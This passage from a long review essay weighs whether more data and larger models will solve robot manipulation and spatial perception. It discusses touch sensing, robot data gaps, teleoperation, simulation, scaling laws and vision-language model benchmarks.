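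Several experiments have compared robots with and without touch. In 2017, Roberto Calandra and colleagues recorded more than 9,000 attempts by a two-fingered gripper with touch-sensitive pads and trained networks to predict whether each grasp would hold. Networks given both touch and images predicted better than those given images alone. In 2025, Jiawen Yu and colleagues added force readings to a vision-language-action model for tasks such as inserting a plug. On average, their model's success rate was about 23% higher than that of strong models without force readings, and it reached 80% on some tasks. Part of that gain may come from other changes to the network.

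Cameras have been enough for other tasks, such as handling towels and T-shirts. In a passage that Brooks quotes, his colleague Benjie Holson explains that the robot only has to pinch, pull and let go, that it can see whether it has hold of the cloth, and that an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. More surprisingly, in OpenAI's 2018 Dactyl project, a five-fingered robot hand learned to turn a block to requested positions without using the touch sensors in its fingertips. OpenAI left them out because they were hard to simulate accurately.

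*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Nvidia, includes the most demanding camera-only tasks. The humanoid's controller received images from a camera on the head and one on each wrist, along with the robot's joint positions. Its tasks included rubbing a single card off a tightly stacked deck, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. Malik considers touch essential for bottle caps, and most people would probably say the same of the cards. The robot's scores rose steadily with more training video, so robots can do more touch-heavy work without touch sensing than Brooks's essay suggests. But each trained policy had only ten to sixteen attempts per task, too few to distinguish a fairly good robot from a reliable one.

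Reliability at fine work may be where a lack of touch costs most. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) measures how many demonstrations a robot needs as a task allows less room for error, on three tasks that include inserting a peg in a hole. The results fit the formula

log N = m/(P − c) + n

where N is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, P is the permitted error, and m, n and c are constants fitted to each task. As P approaches c, the number of demonstrations heads to infinity. Take made-up values of 1 for m and n, half a millimetre for c, and logarithms to base ten. An error of 1.5 mm then takes 100 demonstrations, 1 mm takes 1,000 and 0.75 mm takes 100,000. Half a millimetre is out of reach with any amount of data.

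A fair test of Brooks's argument would be to fit the formula again for a robot with touch. If c falls, touch does something that no amount of video could. If only m falls, touch just reduces the amount of data needed.

Researchers have begun to collect the recordings that Brooks says are missing. He praises a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that carries a robot hand parallel to the wearer's own. The wearer feels forces at the joints while sensors on the robot hand record contact. *Ego2Real* (2026) trains two-handed manipulation on first-person recordings of video and touch. If such recordings are necessary, claim (b) as stated fails for manual work, because it relies on ordinary recorded media. This would not refute claim (c), which allows any kind of data, because people could in principle record touch at scale too.

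### Where the 100,000 years come from

Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. In his *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), he accepts that learning from data "will eventually produce general-purpose robots" but asks how long that will take. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model, whereas the largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data. At that rate of collection, he writes, a robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would arrive in 100,000 years.

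The 100,000-year figure can be reproduced by assuming that a person reads 250 words a minute without stopping and that a token is three-quarters of a word. That person would read about 175 million tokens a year, or 17.5 trillion in 100,000 years. This matches the "tens of trillions" that Potter (2026) gives for today's largest models in *How to Train Your Robot*. Potter also gives figures for GPT-3 and for the world's stock of good, accessible text.

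The amount of robot data has also changed. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist AI had 270,000 hours (31 years) of recorded manipulation and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. By the following spring, when it released its next model, GEN-1, the company had half a million hours (57 years). The table shows how many times larger the text is than the robot data under each assumption.

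| Text to match | Tokens | Reading time | Gap with 1 year of robot data | Gap with 57 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training set | 300 billion | 1,700 years | 1,700 times | 30 times |
| Goldberg's estimate | 17.5 trillion | 100,000 years | 100,000 times | 1,750 times |
| All good, accessible text | 300 trillion | 1.7 million years | 1.7 million times | 30,000 times |

The waiting time depends even more on the rate of collection. At the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist reported in 2025, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. If the company doubled its rate every year, it would take about eleven years. Goldberg's editorial uses a constant rate, its least plausible assumption.

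However, some of the comparison favours Goldberg. Generalist's total includes recordings from handheld and wearable devices as well as robots. In June 2026 he still estimated the stock of robot data at a few years, according to Leiphone's *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？*, which carries a Chinese version of his talk. He also argued that robots may need more data than language models do, because a humanoid with dexterous hands has more than fifty joints to control, while text is a one-dimensional sequence and an image has two dimensions.

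Nobody knows how much data a robot needs, which is the calculation's weakest point. The time a person would take to read the text has no fixed relation to what a network learns from an hour of wiping tables. Robots also don't have to learn each task from scratch. *Physical AI* cites evidence that a pretrained robot model needs a third to a fifth as much data for a new task as one trained on that task alone.

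### Teleoperation and robots at work

During teleoperation, a computer records the camera images and the state of every joint, and a network later learns to predict the next movement from them. This data fits the robot exactly, because the robot's own body produced it. But recording an hour of data takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching and that, as far as he understands, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

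In It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, the robotics researcher Chris Paxton credits much of the recent progress to cheaper equipment, namely ALOHA, a set of arms for teleoperation, and UMI, a handheld gripper that records a person's movements with no robot present. He expects that teleoperation will eventually not supply enough data and that robots will collect most later data themselves.

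Generalist's large-scale model GEN-1 raised average success rates to 99% on tasks where earlier models managed 64%, according to an April 2026 article in The Robot Report, and each result took only one hour of data from the robot used. Generalist said that the model doesn't solve all tasks and that some need better than 99%. A robot that repeats a one-minute job with 99% success fails about five times in an eight-hour shift.

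Goldberg would rather collect data from robots doing commercial work. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. They drop something a few times an hour, and a person steps in. The company used what the machines learned from sorting to help teach them to stack, a rather different skill. Goldberg calls this a data flywheel, in which working robots collect data that improves them, and the improvement puts more robots to work.

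To get robots good enough to start the flywheel, Goldberg recommends what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. It combines learned components with separate modules for jobs such as tracking an object or planning a path, which engineers can test and replace one at a time. The drawback is that the data would lack variety, since sorting a billion packages would not teach a robot to make a bed. Large research datasets have a milder form of this problem. Goldberg co-wrote the paper on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled dataset with about 160,000 tasks, and pointed out in his 2026 talk that the most common words in the task descriptions are "pick", "move" and "push".

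### Video of people

Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing hands at work. But video doesn't record motor commands, and it is hard to recover precise three-dimensional movement from two-dimensional images. In 2025 he didn't expect this problem to be solved in the foreseeable future.

*EgoScale* shows that a rough solution can be useful. Zheng and colleagues started with 20,854 hours of video that people recorded with head-mounted cameras in homes, shops and factories. Software estimated the camera's movement and the positions of 21 points on each hand. The team converted these points into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints, and described the arm by the wrist's movement relative to its starting position, so that turning the head did not count as moving the arm. A vision-language-action model learned to predict these movements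 from the images. It then trained on 50 hours of people and four hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, filmed from matching angles. Finally, it trained on 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each test task, or 20 for rolling up a shirt.

Pretraining on human video raised the average task-completion score by more than 55% over training from scratch. For most tasks it also beat pretraining on the carefully matched set alone, even though the estimated hand positions were noisy. With the matched set added, a single robot demonstration was enough to reach up to 88% success at folding shirts, though that set already included related folding tasks. The training also carried over to a robot with three-fingered hands.

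This is some of the best evidence for (b) in robotics, because recorded human behaviour supplied nearly all the data. However, the cameras sat where a robot's eyes would be, with the hands in view, unlike in ordinary internet footage. The 20,854 hours of video come to only 2.4 years, while YouTube has 35,000 years, most of which would be harder to use.

### Why simulation works better for legs than for hands

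A simulator can produce years of experience in a day and label every movement correctly. Training in simulation has largely worked for walking. Malik's group trained its four-legged robot entirely in simulation, and Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs. The policy then controlled real robots without further training.

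Hands are harder to control than legs because their contact with objects is more complex. A foot meets the ground in a fairly simple way, and a controller can compensate for small errors at the next step. A finger's grip on a glass depends on slight deformations and on friction that varies with microscopic features of the surface. Goldberg writes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, and that robots trained in simulation often fail when they handle real objects.

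Dactyl is a partial exception, since OpenAI trained that hand in simulation too. OpenAI varied the simulator's friction, weights and other properties at random, so that the real world would look like one more variation. That worked for turning a block in the palm, but it doesn't solve the problem for cloth, liquid or peanut butter, whose physics is much harder to write down.

### What the robot scaling laws measure

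If robots improve with data as predictably as language models do, researchers could estimate how much data robots need instead of guessing. In 2024, Sebastian Sartor and Neil Thompson pooled 327 robotics papers and found that performance improves roughly as a power law with data, model size and computing power. Because the papers cover different robots and tasks, pooling them can show a general tendency but can't give a company a dependable forecast. Later studies reviewed in *Teach and Grow* (2026) find that varying the objects and settings often helps more than further repetitions with the same ones.

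Generalist AI has run the largest controlled version. It pretrained models of several sizes on different amounts of data, then trained them further on 16 sets of tasks. The error on a new task followed

L(D) = (Dc/D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movements in pretraining, and Dc and α are fitted constants. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. The company saw an echo of Moravec's paradox in this, because language models had shown the same stalling only at much smaller sizes.

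L is the error in predicting the next movement in a recording, and it can be a poor measure of success for two reasons. First, errors build up over a real task. If each of 200 decisions has a 0.1% chance of ruining the task, the robot succeeds 82% of the time, but at 1% it succeeds only 13% of the time. Second, L also counts harmless differences as errors. If the person in the recording reached around the left of a cup and the robot would reach around the right, the error is large even though both ways work. The average of the two movements would knock the cup over.

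Generalist therefore also ran blind tests on real robots, and success rose with more pretraining data, up to 99% for some tasks with plenty of task-specific practice. *EgoScale* reports the same pattern for human video. The models' prediction error fell by about the same amount with every doubling of data, and models with lower error did better on the robot. The fit is extremely close, but it rests on five dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and this trend can't continue forever because the error would eventually fall below zero.

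*Physical AI*, an October 2026 review of the field, concludes that there is still no dependable link between prediction error and success on a working robot. One reason is that robot tests are slow, which limits the number of attempts. With 20 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate will often be anywhere from 30% to 70%. In *Mind to Hand* (2025), a scaling law accurately predicted validation loss when a model was trained on the same recordings many times, but models trained without varied images did poorly once the lighting and viewpoint changed.

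*The Curse of Precision* avoids the problem by measuring success directly. The failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations on all three tasks. This law is the best of its kind, but it is little guide to how a robot would perform in a home kitchen, because the tasks are narrow and the demonstrations came from scripts or trained programs. *Teach and Grow* points out that no existing law describes a robot that keeps turning new experience into lasting skills after deployment.

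### Self-driving as the longest test

Companies have been trying to learn driving from data for longer than any other physical skill. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, whose taxis now carry passengers in several US cities. Remote staff guide the taxis through unfamiliar situations.

In his 2026 talk, Goldberg used self-driving cars to question whether data is all a robot needs. He said Tesla has gathered about nine billion miles of driving, roughly 50 times as much as Waymo. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 34,000 years of experience, within a factor of three of his figure of 100,000 years, while Waymo's share would be about 700 years. Yet he said Waymo tends to do better on measures such as how often a person has to take over.

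The comparison is imperfect because, as Goldberg acknowledged, Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A fleet's total mileage also differs from the mileage that a company keeps and trains on. Goldberg's contacts at Waymo told him that the system uses a great deal of learning but also many conventional modules. The case supports his recommendation to combine the two, and slightly supports Brooks's view, since an extra sensor may have helped more than extra miles.

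Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, thinks the pace of self-driving cars is a poor guide to how fast other robots will progress. He gave his reasons in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (transcript in Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*). In 2009, software could not reliably recognize what was on the road or work out what a "slippery floor" sign implies. Models can now do both. Most mistakes with dishes or laundry also do little harm, so a robot can fix them and learn from them, which is rarely possible at a junction.

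### The debate in Atlanta

In May 2025, the robotics conference ICRA closed with a debate on whether data will solve robotics, with Goldberg in the chair. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), in *Data will solve robotics and automation*, published the exchange alongside his editorial. The main arguments, drawn from MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* and from Grassmann (2025), in *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, were these:

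| Data will solve robotics | Data will not solve robotics |
|---|---|
| Daniela Rus: clean physical models fail outside controlled settings, so robots need experience. | Leslie Kaelbling: systems without models work until they suddenly don't, which is unacceptable where safety matters. |
| Russ Tedrake: as demonstrations grew, robots began to recover from mistakes without anyone programming the recovery. | Aude Billard: robot data is scarce and tasks vary endlessly, so an example helps only if it adds new information. |
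| Animesh Garg: learning from data gives a divided field a common base, and theory can follow. | Frank Park: a system that is right 99% of the time can still fail catastrophically, and knowledge of physics saves data and energy. |

Most of the live audience leaned towards the right-hand column, according to Wang, who was there. That may reflect experience of putting learned systems to work. The organizers assigned the speakers to the two camps, so that division is not evidence of how experts split, and Grassmann notes that all six drifted towards a mixture of data and models during the event. An audience question about synthetic data showed how blurred the line between data and models is, since a simulator that generates data is itself a model that people wrote.

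Tedrake and Rus also supported (b) less than their side of the motion suggests, because both argued for large amounts of a different kind of data. Tedrake said that applying pretrained language models directly to robots is insufficient and that robots need sensors for force and touch. Rus records volunteers' fingertip pressure, muscle movements and gaze as they cook.

### Levine's reply

When Patel asked how far robot data falls short, Levine declined to count tokens because successive moments of a robot's experience are nearly the same. He estimated that the datasets companies use to train multimodal models are 10 to 100 times larger than the robot data. Goldberg's gap is at least a thousand times larger than Levine's, mainly because they compared different things.

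More important, he thinks the right question is how much data a robot needs to become useful enough that people will keep it running, not how much it needs in total. From then on, it collects more data as it works. Once a robot is competent enough, people can also teach it with little effort. Levine's team found that they could improve a model by standing beside the robot and telling it to put the cup in the sink.

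He also expects skills to combine in ways nobody recorded. One of the company's robots picked up two T-shirts by accident, folded one and threw the other back in the bin, and did the same when the team repeated the situation. During a visit, Patel turned a pair of shorts inside out, and the robot turned them right side out before folding them. Holson had just proposed a similar test, hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, as something today's humanoids can't do. The robot's handling of the shorts is the kind of generalization that Brooks says such robots lack, though it was a single case and not a controlled experiment.

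But Levine doesn't think a robot can learn everything from watching. He compared learning from passive video to watching sport for a year without knowing that you will then have to play tennis. Someone who knew in advance would watch the right things. For the same reason, he expects a model that already controls robots to learn more from human video, which puts him close to Malik's view that action teaches a system what to look for.

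Goldberg and Levine both want a data flywheel, in which deployed robots collect data that improves them, but they disagree about how to start it. Goldberg would start with engineered modules on a narrow job, and Levine with a general model and a person on hand to help. In 2025, Levine's median estimate was that a robot able to run a household by itself was five years away, and he hoped to have something useful at work within one or two. In 2026, according to the podcast Automated, he was still stressing collecting the right real-world data and improving robots through deployment.

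### Vedder's plan

In the 2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, robotics researcher Kyle Vedder argues that robots will follow the path of language models. Companies will pretrain large models to imitate recorded behaviour, then improve them by reinforcement learning, which now uses most of the computing power in language model training. He notes that GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released vision-language model whose pretraining included both first-person video of people and teleoperated robot data, and that it can control robots on basic tasks without further training. Multimodal models and robot models are therefore already becoming less distinct.

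He agrees with Goldberg that the field is short of data, since robots have no equivalent of the web. But he doesn't think collecting more demonstrations will be enough, because imitation leaves robots unreliable, as it did language models. The usual fix is DAgger, in which a person corrects the robot in situations where its own policy goes wrong, and the corrections go into the next round of training. Doing that for every new task would take far too much human work.

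Reinforcement learning would replace the human corrections, but it takes huge numbers of attempts, and real robots are slow and break things. Vedder proposes building a simulation from a real setting, letting the robot practise there, and then returning it to the real world. He specifies a traditional simulator with hand-written physics rather than a learned world model.

Goldberg trusts simulation least for hands, and Levine expects the best synthetic experience to come from a learned model, which can pick up fine details that nobody knows how to write as equations. Levine adds that practice in a simulator can't teach a robot anything about the world that the simulator doesn't already contain. Vedder's plan can therefore succeed only if its simulations model contact accurately enough, or if the robot has already learned so much from real data that practice in a slightly inaccurate simulation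 still helps.

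## Do larger multimodal models see and reason about space reliably?

Levine and Vedder both want to build robots on vision-language models, so their robots would have the same blind spots as those models. If Malik is right that AI put language before perception, there should be many, and early tests found them. In 2024, models that did well on university exam questions often couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped. Scores have risen steeply since then, but people disagree about whether scaling caused the rise and whether the remaining errors will disappear.

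### Five tests of seeing

The puzzles in these tests need no specialist knowledge. The newest test, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), has 388 questions modelled on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development.

The early model scores in the table come from the first evaluations on each test. The recent scores for BLINK, VSI-Bench and MMSI-Bench come from *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), whose developers re-ran current models. The other two recent scores come from Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, which tested its own models. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) quotes the older of these.

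| Test | Typical task | People | Early model | Recent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK (2024) | Say which of two marked points in a photograph is nearer | 95.7% | GPT-4V, 51% | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 89.2% |
| Vision Language Models Are Blind (2024) | Count how often two lines cross | about 100% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 75% | Qwen3-VL-32B, 87.0% |
| VSI-Bench (2024) | Judge the size of a room from a video | 79% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 45.4% | GPT-6 Astra, 59.8% |
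| MMSI-Bench (2025) | Combine several photographs to work out a layout | 97% | o3, about 40% | GPT-6 Astra, 57.9% |
| BabyVision (2026) | Follow a line through a tangle | 94.1% | Gemini 3 Pro, 49.7% | Qwen3.8-27B, 65.7%, or 85.6% with code |

The gap has narrowed on every test, most of all on BLINK, where GPT-4V scored not far above the roughly 38% that guessing gives. But the figures depend on how the test is run. Qwen's own report gives its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model 69.1% on BLINK, while the *PhysBrain 1.5* re-run gives it 81.7%. That difference of more than 12 points is about twice the remaining gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and people. The re-run also used low thinking settings, which may have held the frontier models back.

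A model's scores can also vary widely between tests. In the same re-run, Claude Opus 5 reached 85.5% on BLINK but only 21.3% on VSI-Bench, below GPT-4o's 34.0% from 2024.

Results are similar on tests that require action. *TuringSpace* (2026) uses interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots, and counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds on all three versions. People solved 84.8% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, the best model, solved 58.4%. In *SpaceAct* (2026), models act step by step in three-dimensional environments. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 84.1%, but seven other frontier models averaged 25.6%. None of the nine models that finished the test solved its hardest maze.

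Multimodal models are still weak at exact measurement. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) tested whether 18 frontier models could reconstruct a scene from several views. In all three kinds of scene, every model reproduced the general arrangement of objects better than their measurements, and the difference was largest for objects on a tabletop. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 97.6% of questions about height correctly but only 27.4% of those about distance. Its overall score was 71.8%, slightly below the 74.2% of the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A robot reaching for a glass has to get the distance right, so this weakness matters more for physical work than the overall scores suggest.

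### One puzzle in full

Chen and colleagues show a model a picture of a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, and ask which of three coloured bins each object goes into. Winding, crossing lines connect the objects to the bins. The colours follow no recycling rule that the model could recall, so the only way to find out is to follow the lines.

A person traces the cup's line with a finger, continuing in the same direction at each crossing, and reaches the blue bin. The newspaper's line ends at the yellow bin and the apple core's at the green bin.

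Gemini 3 Pro answered green for the cup, yellow for the newspaper and blue for the apple core. In its written reasoning, the cup's line goes left, curves down the outside of the maze, runs along the bottom and rises to the green bin. The core's line goes left and then down into the blue bin. The model had moved onto the wrong line at a crossing, which swapped the bins for the cup and the core. It then gave the newspaper the remaining bin, so it got its one correct answer by elimination.

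Chen and colleagues attribute the models' errors to translating images into words. Near a crossing, "goes left, then down" can describe more than one line, whereas a person can follow a particular line by eye. On the benchmark's puzzles about connecting lines, adults scored 89.5% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.2%. The same model scored 67.9% on puzzles about logical patterns, which are easier to put into words. On a smaller set of 20 questions given to children at one school, six-year-olds beat Gemini 3 Pro by about 20 points, and most of the other models did worse than three-year-olds.

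### Why a model can miss what is in the picture

One proposed cause is the image encoder. Many developers use encoders like CLIP, which learned to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. The caption "a dog on a beach" fits the photograph equally well whichever way the dog is facing, so this training does little to make the encoder record the direction. In 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues collected pairs of photographs that look clearly different to people but have nearly identical CLIP vectors, and found that multimodal models often couldn't tell them apart.

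Models can also answer questions about images using patterns learned from text, without relying on the image. One earlier study that Chen and colleagues cite found that models could score 42.9% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images, without seeing the images. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tests for this problem with classic optical illusions. Suppose a drawing shows two lines of the same length that look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A model may answer "equal" because its training text described the illusion. Lengthening one line changes the right answer, but many models gave the same answer as before when the illusions were changed in this way.

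The third concerns geometry. In a single photograph, a small chair nearby can look the same as a large one far away. A moving camera resolves this, because near objects shift more than distant ones. Models usually see a video as a few dozen separate frames, and standard tests rarely reveal the problem this causes. *Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested an image model with 32 frames from each video, one frame, written captions of the frames, or the question alone. On popular tests such as VideoMME and EgoSchema, the model beat chance by more than 20 points using captions alone, so these tests mostly measure what a summary can convey. On VSI-Bench, it scored below chance even with 32 frames.

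Several experiments try to find where in the network these failures arise. In 2025, Stephanie Fu and colleagues at Berkeley compared whole vision-language models with a direct reading of their image encoders. To match a point in one photograph to a point in another, for example, the direct reading picks the point with the most similar encoder vector. The encoders did well on such tasks, while the complete models often fell to near chance. The visual information was still available throughout the network, but the language model wasn't using it. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites other research that also places the limit in the language model.

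The encoder can lose information too, though. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) uses pictures of dense grids and a probe, a small network that predicts each cell's content from the encoder's output. The probe recovered 81.6% of the cells for the smaller Qwen3-VL models but only 72.3% for the larger ones, which have a bigger encoder. The larger models still did better on the task, and their improvement seems to come mainly from the language part making better use of less information from the encoder.

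Qwen3.8-27B scored 20 points higher on BabyVision when it could run code on the images, for example to enlarge part of one or trace a line pixel by pixel. So a good share of its errors without code came from misreading the picture rather than misunderstanding the question. Claim (b) counts such tools as part of the system. But writing a program is too slow for a robot that has to catch a falling cup.

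Even with such methods, the results remain uneven. In *MarrBench* (2026), which gives frontier agents classic computer vision tasks, Gemini 4 Argon had the best overall score, 65.2 out of 100. It scored 94.7 on document layout and 62.1 on scientific images. In a picture of a circuit board, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol marked one defect and missed a thin trace.

### Does size help?

Saxena and colleagues tested 19 open models from four families, ranging from about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters, on more than 29,000 questions each. The largest model in each family was usually the best or close to it. But in 375 of 10,434 comparisons on particular kinds of question (3.6%), a smaller model beat a larger one by a margin that met the researchers' threshold. On the BLINK benchmark, the rate was 14.4%.

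The largest reversal was on BLINK's jigsaw questions, where a model chooses which of two pieces completes a picture. Qwen3-VL's 4-billion-parameter model scored 84% and its 30-billion-parameter model 60%. Guessing would score 50% on average. The 4-billion model was right and the 30-billion model wrong on 45 questions, and the reverse was true on nine. The 30-billion model activates only 3 billion parameters for each token, so it isn't clearly the larger, but a model that uses all 32 billion of its parameters for each token also trailed the 4-billion model, by 22 points.

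Most of the other reversals are less convincing. Only 133 of the 375 pass a standard significance test, and chance could produce that many in more than ten thousand comparisons. Saxena and colleagues also switched off the models' thinking modes. They note that models in one family may differ in their training data and image encoders as well as in size.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, looked for the level below which scaling cannot push the error. They ran 26 open models on four tests with detailed images, and varied the image size from 224 pixels to 8K. They then fitted a formula of the same shape as the one for Chinchilla:

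L(N, R) = E + A/N^a + B/R^b

Here L is the share of wrong answers, N is the size of the language part, and R is the number of vectors the model receives for the image. E is again the part of L that scaling can't remove. Adding the two penalties fitted the results better than multiplying them, which suggests a bigger language part and a more detailed view of the image help separately.

The size of the benefit depends on the model family. The median exponent a was 0.59 for the Qwen models and 0.19 for the InternVL models. Halving the penalty A/N^a therefore requires a language part about 3 times as large for Qwen and about 38 times as large for InternVL.

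Zhao and colleagues also tracked each question across all the sizes in a model series. Scaling helped on about half of the questions, and a fifth were easy for nearly every model. But the models got 31% wrong at almost every setting, and on these the probability of the right answer rose by only 0.014 between the settings that used the least and the most compute. The skill a question tested explained more of the variation in E than the type of picture did. E was close to zero for most questions about reading text, but 0.78 for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite photographs.

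A fixed third of wrong answers is weaker evidence for a structural limit than it looks, because the models have at most 72 billion parameters and all come from 2025 or earlier. Errors that one generation shares can disappear in the next. The answer key may also be wrong for some questions, as Qwen found in two other tests.

BabyVision scores allow a direct comparison between making a model larger and changing how developers train it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL scored 14.6% with 4 billion parameters, 13.1% with 8 billion, 17.4% with 32 billion and 22.2% with 235 billion, a gain of less than 8 points for a model nearly 60 times as large. Qwen's later models rose from 28.9% in version 3.6 to 65.7% in version 3.8 while staying at 27 billion parameters.

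Scaling may still have contributed to the gain, since the developers may have increased the data and computing power. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the announcement of an earlier model in the series, says that the model was trained on far more visual and text tokens than Qwen3, and credits most of the gains in post-training to a large increase in the number of reinforcement learning tasks. Claim (b) recommends this approach. However, the BabyVision questions have been public since January, and 3.8's score would overstate its general vision if its training included many similar puzzles.

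*Sophon* (2026) also concludes that scale alone is not enough, but it bases this on a single compressed 32-billion-parameter model, which is too little evidence.

### Cambrian-S

Yang and colleagues, who include LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Saining Xie, tested whether models do poorly on spatial questions only because they lack the right training data. They built VSI-590K, a dataset of about 590,000 question-answer pairs. Many came from indoor scans that record where every object is in three dimensions, so a program could generate questions such as how many chairs a room has. Others came from simulated homes, and from YouTube room tours and robot videos, for which software estimated the geometry.

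They first compared the sources on a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on the full dataset raised its VSI-Bench score from 28.5% to 63.2%. ScanNet, a set of annotated real scans, raised it to 56.3% alone, while the YouTube images alone raised it only to 32.5%. The comparison isn't quite fair because ScanNet supplied over four times as many questions and used video instead of still images. But it suggests that models learn geometry poorly from ordinary internet footage unless someone has measured the scene, which is a problem for claim (b).

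The final 7-billion-parameter Cambrian-S scored 67.5%, against 51.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Versions with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters scored 54.8% and 57.3%, so larger models did better with the same recipe. On a version of the test designed to remove questions that models can answer without looking, the 7-billion model scored 59.9% and Gemini 49.1%.

The gains were uneven. In the comparison of sources, the score for counting objects rose from 18.1% to 73.5% and for judging a room's size from 22.2% to 70.1%, but the score for planning a route through the rooms rose only from 24.6% to 36.6%. The training questions covered size, direction, count, distance and the order in which objects appear, but not routes. A person who knows where everything in a flat is can also find the way to the kitchen, so the model probably learned to answer certain kinds of question more than it learned the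 layout.

Yang and colleagues then built VSI-SUPER, a benchmark for problems that more data might not fix. It joins room tours into videos up to four hours long. In one task, the model has to recall, in order, the places where an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, appeared. In the other, it counts all the objects of one type across many rooms. With hour-long videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.5 on recall and 10.9 on counting, and its counts stayed small however many objects there were. Two-hour videos exceeded its input limit. Cambrian-S also fell well short, and the team concluded that scale alone is not sufficient.

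The proposed remedy resembles LeCun's world models. The network learns to predict the embedding of the next frame, and a large prediction error counts as surprise. The system keeps more detail from surprising moments and uses them to divide the video into events. It did much better than Gemini on both tasks.

A reply published the same month, *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025), undermines much of that evidence. Its baseline solved the recall task almost perfectly using only SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. The baseline processes each frame separately, with no language model, memory or modeling of time. The counting task also had a shortcut, because no tour returns to the same room. The Cambrian-S method largely depends on this, whereas a system that recognized rooms it had already seen would give the same count if the video were played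 twice.

The long videos therefore don't show that a model needs to predict the world to keep track of space. The largest model in Cambrian-S also had only 7 billion parameters, so the paper's evidence against scaling is weaker than its conclusion suggests. The uneven gains on VSI-Bench are better evidence of a real limit.

### A passing gap or a structural one?

Optimists can point out that developers have closed some of these gaps cheaply, with small models. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on *TuringSpace*'s puzzles beat general open models more than 250 times its size. PhysBrain 1.5, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 72.5 on 28 tests of spatial and physical understanding, against 73.3 for GPT-6 Astra. If a small model can learn these skills, the network design can't be what prevents a frontier model from learning them. Frontier models presumably need more of the right examples, which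 developers can add. Newer designs like the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 also remove one suspected cause of the gaps, the separate encoder.

Sceptics can answer that such training mostly improves the skills that people thought to test. PhysBrain's developers trained it on a dataset that accompanies MindCube, a test of imagining a scene from other viewpoints, and it scored 86.2% there, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 78.8%. They list no similar training data for MMSI-Bench, where it scored 41.0% and Astra 57.9%. If spatial ability came from one general model of space, training for one test should help more with the other. On this view, each new kind of question will reveal another weakness, and a household robot would face new kinds every day.

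But the same comparison also gives the optimists some support, because Astra beat PhysBrain on the test that PhysBrain's developers hadn't trained for. This suggests that broad training at large scale produces some general spatial ability, though Astra still scored about 40 points below people.

Existing studies can't settle the question because they compare finished models whose training recipes differ between sizes. A better experiment would train models over at least a hundredfold range of computing power on the same mixture of general data, then test them on new kinds of spatial question written after training ended. The models would work without code tools, and each question would come in several versions, as in TuringSpace, to measure reliability. The main result would be E in Zhao and colleagues' formula. If E fell close to the human error rate, which is about 4% on BLINK, the gap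 would be temporary. If E levelled off far above that, while models of the same size that learned to predict embeddings or chose their own camera movements kept improving, the critics would have shown that scaling the present method isn't enough even for seeing.

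## Do models trained on video learn physics?

Many builders of video generators believe that learning to produce the next frames of a video teaches a model physics. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes their argument that nobody could predict how a film of a falling glass continues without some grasp of how things fall. This is Sutskever's argument about the detective novel, applied to pictures instead of words. Claim (b) needs something like this argument to be true, because video is by far the largest record of how objects behave.

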